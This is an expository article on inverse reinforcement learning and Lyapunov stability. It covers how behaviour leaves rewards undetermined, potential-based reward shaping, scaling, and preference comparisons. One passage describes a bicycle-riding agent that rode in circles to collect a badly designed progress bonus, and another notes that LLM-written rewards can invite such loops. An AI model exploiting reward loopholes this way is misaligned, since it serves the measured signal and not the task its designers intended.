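# What behaviour leaves undetermined about rewards and about Lyapunov functions

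## Two inverse problems: from choices to rewards, and from convergence to Lyapunov functions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent moves from state to state in a decision problem and receives a numerical reward at each step. An observer sees the moves and tries to infer the rewards. Stability theory, the branch of mathematics about systems that settle down, contains a similar problem. There the observer knows that a system comes to rest and looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until the system gets there. In both problems, many different functions fit the same behaviour.

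Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced his functions in an 1892 monograph as a way to prove that a motion is stable without solving its equations. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost could be recovered by observing an optimal controller. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the reward problem back to Kalman's question, by way of economists who tried in the 1970s to infer utility functions from observations. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its present form in machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to teach skills to machines, but also hoped to find the reward that a natural system optimizes.

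### Decision problems and their rewards

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets out in its standard form. The environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step. A policy π gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

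The return of a path is the discounted sum of its rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the reward of the first step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of the first three steps and nothing afterwards gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The same three rewards ten steps later are worth only about 0.94. The value function of a policy, V^π(s), is the expected return from state s when the agent follows that policy, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

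V^π(s) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) ].

The value V^π of a state under a policy π is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An optimal policy uses only actions that maximise this sum when the best attainable values replace V^π.

In the inverse problem, an observer knows the environment, sees the policy that an agent derived from an unknown reward function, and has to find that function. This takes an assumption about how the agent gets from reward to policy, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. The simplest assumption is that the agent is optimal. Two common alternatives assume that it takes every action with nonzero probability and is more likely to take better ones.

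Cao and colleagues point out that a long enough record of an agent that keeps trying every action reveals its policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, but that more data would still not determine the reward. They repeat an extreme case from the early literature, in which the reward is the same constant everywhere. All actions are then optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with any optimal agent. For a standard model of noisy choice, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem that behaviour determines the reward only up to a term built from an arbitrary function of the state.

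An observer who only wants to imitate the agent in the same environment can use any reward that reproduces its policy, but one who wants to predict what the agent will do after the environment changes may need the agent's true reward. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's objection to forecasting the effects of a new economic policy from behaviour under the old one, because people's decision rules change when their circumstances do.

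### Systems that settle

A dynamical system is a set of states with a rule for how the state changes. In continuous time the rule is a differential equation, ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of x. In discrete time it is a map that sends each state x to the next state x′. A resting point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. It is stable if paths that start close enough to it remain close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Its basin of attraction is the set of states from which paths converge to it.

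A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that strictly falls along every path until the system reaches rest. By convention, V is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. Inside a basin, where every path ends at the resting point, this convention restricts V very little. A continuous V that falls along every path must be lowest at the resting point, and subtracting a constant makes that lowest value zero. For example, the system ẋ = −x slides along a line towards 0, and the function V = x² changes at the rate 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at rest. This shows, without solving for x, that the system converges.

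Lyapunov's own theorem shows that a system with a Lyapunov function is stable. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, surveys the many versions of the converse, which starts from stability and shows that such a function exists. For a system whose rule does not change with time, the central result is that every asymptotically stable resting point has a Lyapunov function. José Luis Massera proved this before 1950 for rules that are smooth enough. By the mid-1950s, Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil had independently shown that an infinitely differentiable function exists even when the rule is only continuous. Proving that a function exists does not give a formula for it, however. For linear systems, finding one reduces to algebra, but Kellett describes the search for an explicit function as hard for nonlinear systems in general.

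The theorem requires convergence. A frictionless pendulum keeps returning to its starting state, so no function of that state can keep decreasing as it swings. One could ask instead for a function that never increases, but Kellett notes that for some systems that are stable without converging, even this weaker function has to depend on time.

The second inverse problem, then, is to find a Lyapunov function given the system and the fact that it converges.

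### A Lyapunov function as an implicit objective

Such a function can arguably be read as what a system is, in effect, minimizing. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, proposes to recognise optimization from the outside, by how a system moves. An optimizing system tends to evolve from a broad basin of attraction towards a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed. A building crew sealed in a chamber with materials and a blueprint qualifies, because the crew will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down overnight. A satellite does not, because a nudge leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return. The definition doesn't separate a part that optimizes from a part that is optimized, so a tree can qualify as well as a robot. Flint observes that dynamical systems theory already calls this a system with an attractor. When the attractor is asymptotically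 stable, a converse theorem supplies a quantity that falls along every path in the basin, and it is natural to describe the system as pushing that quantity down.

One of Flint's examples also shows that more than one objective can fit the same behaviour. A short program computes √2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program runs, it still arrives at √2. Flint allows any starting number, but a negative estimate such as −1 leads to −√2 instead, so the basin of attraction is smaller than Flint claims. With Flint's step size and any positive start up to 15, both (x² − 2)² and the distance |x − √2| fall at every step, so someone who sees only the sequence of estimates can't tell which of the two is in the code.

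The direction in which a system moves does little to identify its objective, even if we assume that it takes the steepest route downhill. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) examines theories in which the brain follows the steepest descent of some cost, and points out that "steepest" has no meaning until one has chosen a metric, a way of measuring the length of a step. With the ordinary metric, ẋ = −x is steepest descent on x²/2. If the metric is multiplied by 4x², the same motion is steepest descent on x⁴, except at 0, where the factor vanishes. Away from the resting set, such a metric exists for every smooth Lyapunov function. Fixing the function does not determine the metric either. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) treats the search for the metric as a separate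 inverse problem that generally has several solutions.

A converging system can therefore always be read as decreasing a Lyapunov function, and many different functions fit the same system. Flint's definition requires only a basin and a target. It does not rank the states in between, and Lyapunov functions for the same system can differ in that ranking, among other things.

### Classes that an observation cannot separate

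To compare the two problems, we need a way to describe how much an observation leaves undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats an observation as a function f that takes a reward function and returns what the observer would see with unlimited data, such as a policy or a ranking of paths. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same equivalence class when f(R₁) = f(R₂). An observer with unlimited data can therefore identify the class containing the true reward, but cannot distinguish between rewards within it.

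Skalse and colleagues order observations by ambiguity. They call f no more ambiguous than g, written f ≤ g, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Every class of f is then contained in a class of g. If the converse does not hold, f is strictly less ambiguous than g and divides rewards into finer classes.

For example, a problem might have one state and two actions, left and right. A reward function is then a pair of numbers (l, r), or a point in the plane.

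- Suppose the observer learns which actions are optimal. The plane splits into three classes: l > r, l < r and the diagonal l = r.
- Suppose instead that the agent makes mistakes in a known way, choosing left over right with odds e^(l − r). Its choice frequencies reveal the difference l − r, and the classes are lines parallel to the diagonal. Each line lies inside one of the three regions above, so the fallible agent gives away strictly more than the perfect one.
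- Suppose the observer learns only the sum l + r. The points (2, 1) and (1, 2) have the same sum and different best actions, while (2, 1) and (3, 1) have the same best action and different sums. Neither the sum nor the best action is the finer observation.

Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever two observations are incomparable in this way, an observer who has both knows strictly more than one who has only either of them. They also show that anything computed from an observation is at least as ambiguous as the observation itself.

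The same order applies to the uses of a reward. If h is what we ultimately want to compute, an observation f is sufficient exactly when f ≤ h. In the example, knowing the difference l − r is enough to find the best action.

The definition carries over to Lyapunov functions with one adjustment. A reward and a behavioural model together determine a policy, but the same Lyapunov function can fit different systems. For example, x² decreases under both ẋ = −x and ẋ = −5x. We therefore fix the system and take the observation to be a fact about V relative to that system. The crudest such fact is whether V decreases along every path. All the functions that do so form a single class, and convergence alone does not distinguish between them.

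Finer observations can be defined, though nobody could make them by watching the system move. One is the order in which V ranks the states. Two functions give the same order exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, which is called a monotone reparametrization. A still finer observation is the rate at which V falls at each state. If two continuous functions fall at the same rates, their difference is constant along each path. All paths in a basin end at the same resting point, so this constant is the same throughout the basin, and the rates determine V there up to an additive constant.

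For ẋ = −x, the functions x² and x⁴ rank the states in the same order but fall at different rates. A third function, equal to x² for x ≥ 0 and 3x² for x < 0, also falls along every path, but it ranks −1 above 1, while the other two rank them equally. No path passes through both −1 and 1, so the system's behaviour does not determine how to rank them.

### Where the two problems differ

A policy is evidence about a reward because the agent could have done something else. If an optimal agent takes action a in some state, then for every other action b available there, the expected reward plus discounted future value of a is at least that of b. The policy gives no information about the reward beyond these inequalities. If the agent has only one action in each state, there are no inequalities to satisfy, so every reward function is consistent with the policy.

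A closed-loop system has no choices left to make, because its controller or policy is already fixed. A Lyapunov function V must decrease from each state to the next, a requirement that involves no comparison with actions the system could have taken instead. A constant reward therefore fits every policy, whereas a constant V fits no system that moves.

A Lyapunov function is also a different kind of object from a reward. A reward belongs to a step and a Lyapunov function to a state, and its nearest relative in a decision problem is the value function. To see this, count costs instead of rewards and leave out the discounting. Let c(x) be the cost of the step from x to x′, positive except at rest, and let J(x) be the total cost still to come, assuming it is finite. Then J(x) = c(x) + J(x′), so

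J(x) − J(x′) = c(x) > 0.

The cost still to come falls at each step by exactly the cost just paid, which makes J a Lyapunov function.

The argument also works in reverse. If V is any continuous Lyapunov function that is zero at rest, and each step from x to x′ has cost V(x) − V(x′), then the costs along a path add up to V at the starting state. Every such function is therefore the total future cost for some positive step cost. The rate at which V decreases, with its sign reversed, corresponds to a reward. The function in Massera's converse theorem, as Kellett presents it, has this form explicitly, since it integrates a measure of the distance from rest over the whole future path.

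An agent's choices depend on the sum of immediate reward and future value, and Cao and colleagues regard separating the two as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning. For a closed-loop system the separation is trivial, because subtracting along a path gives the rate of fall of V, and summing that rate recovers V. The difficulty is instead that convergence determines neither V nor its rate of fall.

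With discounting, the match is no longer exact, because a discounted value function can fail to be a Lyapunov function even when every step before the system comes to rest has a positive cost. Suppose a path has a cost of 1 on its first step, 10 on its second and nothing after that. Without discounting, the remaining cost falls from 11 to 10 to 0. With γ = ½, it starts at 1 + ½ · 10 = 6 and rises to 10 after the first step, because the large cost is now one step closer and is no longer discounted.

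## Rewarding progress along a route: potential shaping and positive scaling

Designers of learning agents often add extra rewards to the ones that define a task, to guide the agent before it first succeeds. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which policy is optimal, but one kind, potential shaping, never does. Potential shaping is therefore a basic ambiguity of the inverse problem, because an observer of an optimal agent cannot tell whether its reward includes such a term.

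### A bonus that makes circling pay

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it received a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the rest.

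*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of seminar slides, reduces the problem to a row of four positions and a goal, without discounting. Each step has a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which has a reward of 100. Suppose the agent also gets a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal except the one that enters it. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip adds 1 to the total, and an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that goes to the goal.

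Discounting limits this gain but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent starts two steps from the goal, γ is 0.9, and each step closer earns a bonus of 1. Going straight there earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in bonuses. Shuttling between distances 2 and 1 earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. The agent prefers the goal only if the reward for reaching it is more than about 3.74. With γ = 0.99, that reward has to be more than about 48.7.

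The same fault can appear in rewards that language models write. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer paths or delay the end of a task. A bonus given once per milestone can't accumulate this way, but it can still change which paths the agent prefers.

The remedy is to subtract, when the agent retreats, exactly the bonus it gained by approaching. Klassen assigns the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, assigns the goal 9 as well, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, the same as before the bonus was added.

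### Why every path gains the same amount

With discounting, the term to add to the reward of a step from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted sum of these terms over the first T steps is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore adds −Φ(s₀) over any infinite path.

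Take Φ = −distance to the goal, with γ = 0.9 and a start at distance 2. Every path should gain exactly 2:

| Path, as distances from the goal | Shaping rewards | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal: 2, 1, 0, 0, … | 1.1, 1, 0, 0, … | 1.1 + 0.9 = 2 |
| Standing still: 2, 2, 2, … | 0.2 at every step | 0.2/0.1 = 2 |
| Shuttling: 2, 1, 2, 1, … | 1.1, −0.8, 1.1, −0.8, … | 0.38/0.19 = 2 |
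| Walking away: 2, 3, 4, … | −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, … | −7 + 9 = 2 |

On the last path the potential is unbounded, but the sum still converges because the distance grows by only 1 per step while γᵀ shrinks geometrically.

Individual shaping rewards can look perverse. Standing still earns 0.2 at every step, and an agent that retreats from distance 20 to 21 earns 20 − 0.9 · 21 = 1.1. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that every continuous potential gives some small steps the wrong sign. Steps in a loop may therefore earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this correction to the common description that a loop earns no shaping reward.

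Without discounting, the shaping reward for Φ = −distance is the amount by which a step reduces the distance to the goal. If the agent always heads for the goal, this distance is a Lyapunov function of the resulting closed-loop system, so the shaping reward is the function's decrease at each step.

### What shaping does to values

Shaping also changes the value function in a simple way. Start from the Bellman equation for any policy π, subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

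V^π(s) − Φ(s) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V^π(s′) − Φ(s′)) ].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with V^π − Φ as the value function. Shaping therefore turns V^π into V^π − Φ. Likewise, the Q-value Q^π(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π, becomes Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s). This shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so their order and the gaps between them stay the same. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal because the identity holds for every policy.

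A potential that also depends on the action lacks this property. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, explain that the agent then has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. They found that an earlier method, which learned such a potential from a human's advice, could change the optimal policy. Its inventors had believed that starting the potential at zero made the correction unnecessary.

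If Φ is the optimal value function V*, shaping changes every optimal value to V* − V* = 0. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, other steps give 0, and γ is still 0.9. The optimal values at distances 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 9 and 8.1. After shaping with these values, the step from 2 to 1 gives 0.9 · 10 − 9 = 0, and the final step gives 10 − 10 = 0. The wrong step, from 2 to 3, gives 0.9 · 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. In the original problem, this mistake lowers the best achievable return by the same 1.71. An agent with this reward can act optimally by looking only one step ahead.

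An agent that cares only about arriving and plans its route behaves identically to one that cares nothing about arriving but dislikes every wrong turn by the right amount. Because the second agent's reward is a shaped version of the first's, this holds in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, so an observer cannot tell the two apart by changing the layout of the route.

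### The only addition that is safe everywhere

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved the invariance just derived, which Skalse and colleagues restate as preserving the optimal policies in all environments. The same theorem includes a converse. As *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) restates it, potential shaping is the only term one can add to a reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are.

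Potential shaping is the only bounded added term that is safe in every environment and for every original reward. To see why, suppose F is such a term and let the original reward be zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal and must remain so when F is the only reward, so all policies earn the same total W(s) from a given state s. Now change the environment so that one action a in state s leads to a different state s′. A policy that never takes this action earns what it did before, so W stays the same. Taking the action earns F(s, a, s′) + γW(s′), which must equal W(s) because all policies still tie. So F(s, a, s′) = W(s) − γW(s′), which is potential shaping with Φ = −W.

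The argument depends on being free to redirect actions, and the 1999 theorem assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. In practice, the designer usually knows more than that. Someone designing a reward for a robot on a grid may not know where the walls are, but does know that the robot can't jump across the room. Ruling out such jumps leaves far fewer environments in which the reward has to be safe, so an addition to the reward that fails in some impossible environment might be safe in all the possible ones.

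Jenner and colleagues prove that in many such cases, bounded potential shaping is still the only safe addition. They start from a list of transitions that might be possible and consider every environment that uses only those. They assume that whenever a state can lead to two different states, the list includes a way to reach them by two different actions, a condition they call distinguishing actions. At least one of these environments then gives the agent a choice between the two states.

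The condition excludes some cases, such as one where every path begins with a coin toss that the agent can't influence and never returns to. A bonus for heads is safe because it changes no decision, but it isn't potential shaping, which would have to add the same total after heads as after tails.

A deterministic system with one action in each state satisfies the condition trivially, since no state can lead to two others. Only one path leaves each state, so *every* bounded reward is potential shaping, with Φ equal to minus the reward's value function. Deterministic closed-loop systems are of this kind. The result agrees with our earlier finding that behaviour carries no information about a reward when there are no choices.

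Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem shows only that an addition that doesn't come from a potential can't be safe for *all* transition probabilities. It is sometimes misread as saying that any harmless addition has to come from a potential, but in one known environment, many more changes preserve the optimal policies.

### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics, where the work gravity does on a hiker depends only on the heights at the start and end of the walk, not on the route. Jenner and colleagues make the analogy exact by treating states as the nodes of a graph and possible transitions as its edges. They define the discounted gradient of Φ along an edge from s to s′ as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The return of a path is then a discounted line integral. They call a reward conservative if any two infinite paths from the same state have the same return, and prove that a bounded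 reward is conservative exactly when it is the discounted gradient of a bounded potential.

The analogy also gives a local test. In physics, a force field that comes from a potential has zero curl, so it does no net work around any small loop. The discounted counterpart compares the total discounted reward of two-step paths that share a start and an end. On the route to the goal, an agent at distance 2 can end up there again after two steps by stepping forward and back, standing still twice, or stepping back and then forward. The faulty bonus gives these paths 1, 0 and 0.9 respectively, while the shaping term for Φ = −distance gives each of them 0.38. Jenner and colleagues show that checking every pair of such paths is enough to establish that a reward is conservative, if any two steps out of a state can each be followed by one more step to a common state.

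Rewards that differ by potential shaping form an equivalence class. Having one standard member of each class can be useful, for instance to measure how far apart two rewards are while ignoring differences due to shaping. Jenner and colleagues choose the member whose divergence is zero at every state. The divergence at a state is a weighted sum of the rewards on the steps that leave it, minus γ times the weighted sum of the rewards on the steps that enter it. They prove, for finitely many states and actions, that every class contains exactly one such reward, and that it has the smallest weighted sum of squares in the class.

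In the earlier problem with one state and two actions, left and right, a potential has only one value, so shaping adds the same number to both rewards in a pair (l, r). With equal weights, zero divergence means l + r = 0, so the representative of (5, 3) is (1, −1). If the left action has three times the weight of the right one, the condition becomes 3l + r = 0 and the representative is (0.5, −1.5). The choice of representative is therefore a convention. It makes rewards easier to compare, but it isn't evidence that the agent's actual reward has zero divergence.

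### Changing the scale and adding a constant

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every return by c, so better policies remain better in every environment. The 1999 theorem concerns adding a fixed term to the reward, so it doesn't rule out this scaling, which is a second freedom alongside shaping. Multiplying by a negative number would reverse the order of the policies, and multiplying by zero would make them all equal.

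In the problem with two actions, shaping and positive scaling together can turn a reward pair into any other pair with the same optimal action. From (5, 3), shaping reaches every pair with l − r = 2, and scaling then reaches every pair with l > r. With three actions, they cannot always do so. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) have the same best action, but no combination of scaling and shaping turns one into the other.

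Adding a constant b to every reward looks like a third freedom, but over infinite paths it is a special case of shaping. With the constant potential Φ = −b/(1 − γ), the shaping term is

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = b.

Müller and Kudenko give the same formula. With γ = 0.9 and b = 1, the potential is −10 everywhere, and the discounted return of every infinite path rises by 10. A positive affine transformation of the reward is therefore a positive scaling plus a shaping term.

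This fails when episodes can end early. A path that ends after T steps receives the constant only T times, so its return changes by b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which depends on T. For example, let γ = 0.9 and place the agent two steps from a goal that gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. Going to the goal has a return of 0.9 · 3 = 2.7, and wandering forever has a return of 0. Adding 1 to every step's reward raises the return for going to the goal to 2.7 + 1.9 = 4.6, but raises the return for wandering forever to 10. A negative constant can instead make the agent end the episode too soon. If every step's reward is reduced by 1 and the goal is twelve steps away, the agent may do better to jump into a nearby pit because the episode ends there.

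The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) causes the problem because the episode ends before it can shrink to zero. Skalse and colleagues therefore define potential shaping to require that Φ be zero at every terminal state. The potential −b/(1 − γ) violates this condition. If we set Φ to zero at the terminal state and keep it at −b/(1 − γ) elsewhere, the shaping term is b on ordinary steps but b/(1 − γ) on the last one. With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, the shaping term on the last step must be 10 instead of 1 to make up for all the later shaping rewards that the agent will miss. Müller and Kudenko point out that an earlier analysis of constant reward shifts omitted this condition.

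Klassen's potential of 9 at the goal is harmless only because that problem has no discounting and a single place to finish, so every path that finishes has the same 9 left over. With γ = 0.9, a path that finishes after T steps would have 9 · 0.9ᵀ left over, which adds a reward for arriving early that was not in the original task.

The condition also matters for Φ = −distance, which is zero at the goal but perhaps not at other places where an episode can end. If a cliff five steps from the goal keeps its potential of −5, agents will avoid it for a reason that isn't part of the task. If its potential is set to zero, shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but the fatal step from distance 4 earns a shaping reward of 4. Müller and Kudenko warn that large shaping rewards on final steps can draw a learner towards bad endings early in training, even though they can't change which policies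 are optimal.

### What an observer could learn from watching the agent learn

So far we have assumed that the agent has found its optimal policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that the mistakes an agent makes while learning need not reveal a shaping term. The result concerns Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After a step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, the agent moves the entry Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r plus γ times the largest entry for s′.

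Wiewiora compares a learner that starts from a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards with one that starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives none. Suppose Q₀ is zero, Φ = −distance, γ = 0.9 and α = ½, and both learners step from distance 2 to distance 1 with no reward besides the first learner's shaping reward.

- The first learner moves its entry towards the shaping reward of 1.1, from 0 to 0.55.
- The second starts at −2 and moves towards 0.9 · (−1) = −0.9, which is also 1.1 higher. Its entry becomes −1.45.

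Both entries rise by 0.55, so the second is still 2 below the first. By induction, the two tables always differ by Φ(s) if the learners have the same experiences. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, so both learners choose every action with the same probability. Someone who watches all of the learning therefore can't tell a shaping reward from a different set of starting estimates.

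An observer who knows the learner's starting estimates can infer more, because shaping affects how the learner reaches the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal values as the potential. Agents that started with all Q-values at zero improved quickly, while those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending Wiewiora's equivalence to arbitrary learning rules or to neural networks, which don't keep a separate entry for each state.

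Shaping is attractive in practice because bad advice can't change the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) gets the advice from small models that can interpret images. Given two pictures of a simulated robot, such a model picks the one closer to a goal described in words. A second model turns these choices into a score for each picture, and this score serves as the potential, which is set to zero at terminal states.

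On seven tasks, the image models picked the right picture between 48% and 75% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same side. Shaping still sped up learning on the five tasks where the labels were better than chance, and helped slightly on the other two. Using a similar score directly as an extra reward interfered with learning on three of the tasks. In a further test on opening a door, the researchers made every label wrong, and the agents started more slowly but still learned the task.

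The potential in these experiments keeps changing as the score improves. A 2012 theorem covers this case if each step evaluates s with the potential at the time the agent leaves it and s′ with the potential at the time the agent arrives. But the robot agents also learn from stored steps, and the program recomputes the shaping rewards for those steps with the latest potential. According to Bahrpeyma's analysis, each recomputation is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, so it doesn't change the optimal policies. The agent is still learning from a series of slightly different problems, though, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will converge.

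The discount factor in the shaping term also has to match the one the agent uses to add up its rewards. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately break this match when training language agents on long tasks. They add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward but discount later rewards by a smaller factor β. The added term then equals proper shaping for β plus an extra reward of (γ − β)Φ(s′), which favours being in states with high potential. With γ = 0.9, β = 0.45 and Φ = −distance, going straight to the goal from distance 2 gains 1.55, while standing still gains only about 0.36. Success rates were on average about 5 percentage points higher than with training on final outcomes alone, but, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the method no longer guarantees that optimal policies stay the same. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor will also treat as equivalent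 rewards that can lead to different behaviour.

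## Comparing paths and gambles: when only the order counts and when the amounts do

An observer who only watches an optimal agent cannot detect potential shaping or a change of scale, but one who can ask questions may learn more. Much of the work on learning rewards from people relies on a judge who picks the better of two paths. If the judge always picks the path with the higher return, the observer can learn the order of the returns but not the sizes of the differences between them. Economists call the first kind of information *ordinal* and the second *cardinal*.

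If three paths have returns 0, 2 and 3, the cubes of these returns are 0, 8 and 27, which are in the same order, so the judge's ranking fits both sets of numbers. It also fits the results of applying any other strictly increasing function to the returns.

### Gambles fix the relative distances

Now suppose the judge compares gambles over paths and ranks them by expected return. The judge prefers a sure 2 to an even chance of 0 or 3, which has an expected return of 1.5. Cubing the returns to 0, 8 and 27 would reverse this preference, because the gamble would have an expected return of 13.5 against a sure 8, so the judge's choice rules out the cubed returns.

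Further questions narrow things down as far as they can go. If we raise the chance of getting 3, the judge becomes indifferent between the gamble and the sure 2 when that chance reaches 2/3. Any numbers u that describe the judge's preferences must therefore satisfy

u(2) = ⅓u(0) + ⅔u(3).

We can choose u(0) and u(3) freely, as long as u(3) is larger, and these two values then determine u(2). For example, u(0) = 10 and u(3) = 25 give u(2) = 20, so u is the positive affine transformation 10 + 5 · return.

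John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result in 1947. They assumed that the judge can compare any two gambles, that the judge's preferences are transitive and don't jump when probabilities change slightly, and that mixing the same third gamble into both options never reverses a preference. Such a judge acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility. The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) includes a proof that these preferences determine the utility up to a positive affine transformation.

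The theorem concerns the judge's utility, which need not equal the return. A cautious judge might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher expected return. The judge's choices between gambles would then reveal some other function of the return, perhaps its square root.

### Adding over time can do the same work as chance

Squaring a path's return is different from squaring the reward of each step. Suppose one path has step rewards of 3 and 0, and another has 2 and 2. Without discounting, their returns are 3 and 4, so the second path ranks higher. Squaring each step's reward changes the returns to 9 and 8, which reverses the order. Squaring the returns instead gives 9 and 16, which preserves the order, but the squared return is not a sum of step rewards. A second step with reward 2 raises the squared return by 12 if the first step's reward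 was also 2, but by only 4 if it was 0, and a reward function can't give the same step different rewards depending on what came before.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if two reward functions rank all infinite sequences of steps in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then the return under one is a positive affine function of the return under the other. This holds even though the ranking includes no gambles.

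The reason is that sequences can tie. With γ = ½, a path that earns 2 at every step has a return of 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4. A path that alternates between 3 and 0 has a return of 3 + ¾ + 3/16 + …, which is also 4. Any other reward function with the same ranking must preserve this tie. If it gives the three kinds of step the rewards u(0), u(2) and u(3), then

2u(2) = (4/3)u(3) + (2/3)u(0).

Halving both sides gives the same equation as the gamble. The alternating path puts 2/3 of its discounted weight on steps that earn 3, and this fraction acts as a probability. When γ is at least 0.5, some pattern of two kinds of step gives any fraction from 0 to 1, so the ranking of paths determines every reward's relative position between the lowest and the highest.

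When only the order of a function's values matters, we can therefore apply any increasing transformation to it. Rewards lose this freedom when they are added over time or averaged over chance outcomes, because the amounts then matter. A Lyapunov function can keep it because its definition only requires its value to fall, which depends only on the order of its values.

The rule for adding over time needs enough paths to compare and a high enough discount factor. Skalse and Abate were unsure whether γ has to be at least 0.5, but their result fails for small values. Suppose γ = 0.1 and each step earns 0, 2 or 3. The first step on which two paths earn different rewards decides which path ranks higher, because the difference is at least 1 and all later steps can offset at most a third of that. After squaring, the first difference is at least 4 and later steps can offset at most 1. Squaring every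 reward therefore leaves the ranking of all paths unchanged, although the new returns are not an affine function of the old ones.

The environment may also rule out the paths that would tie. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, where no two routes lead to the same state and nothing more happens at the end of a branch, a second reward can reproduce any function of the original return. The last step identifies the whole path, so its reward can make up any difference needed. They regard this as a poor way to write a reward, because the designer has to know the environment in detail and the reward fails in a different one.

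Their theorem also implies that if the cautious judge's utility is the square root of the return, no reward function matches it over all sequences, unless every path has the same return. Whether such a judge should take a risk depends on how much reward has already accumulated along the path, and the reward for a single step cannot depend on that total.

### What each kind of comparison leaves open

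Skalse and colleagues work out how much a judge's answers reveal about the reward, assuming a known environment and unlimited data. They distinguish whole paths, which begin in a possible starting state and go on forever, from fragments, which can start anywhere and have any finite length, including zero. They also consider judges who make mistakes in a known way. Comparisons give no information about steps that can't occur, so the table leaves those out.

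| What the judge compares | What remains undetermined about the reward |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with noise of a known form | Nothing |
| Whole paths, with noise of a known form | Shaping with a potential that is equal on all starting states |
| Gambles over whole paths, without noise | The same shaping, and positive scaling |
| Whole paths, without noise | At least the same shaping and positive scaling, and sometimes more |
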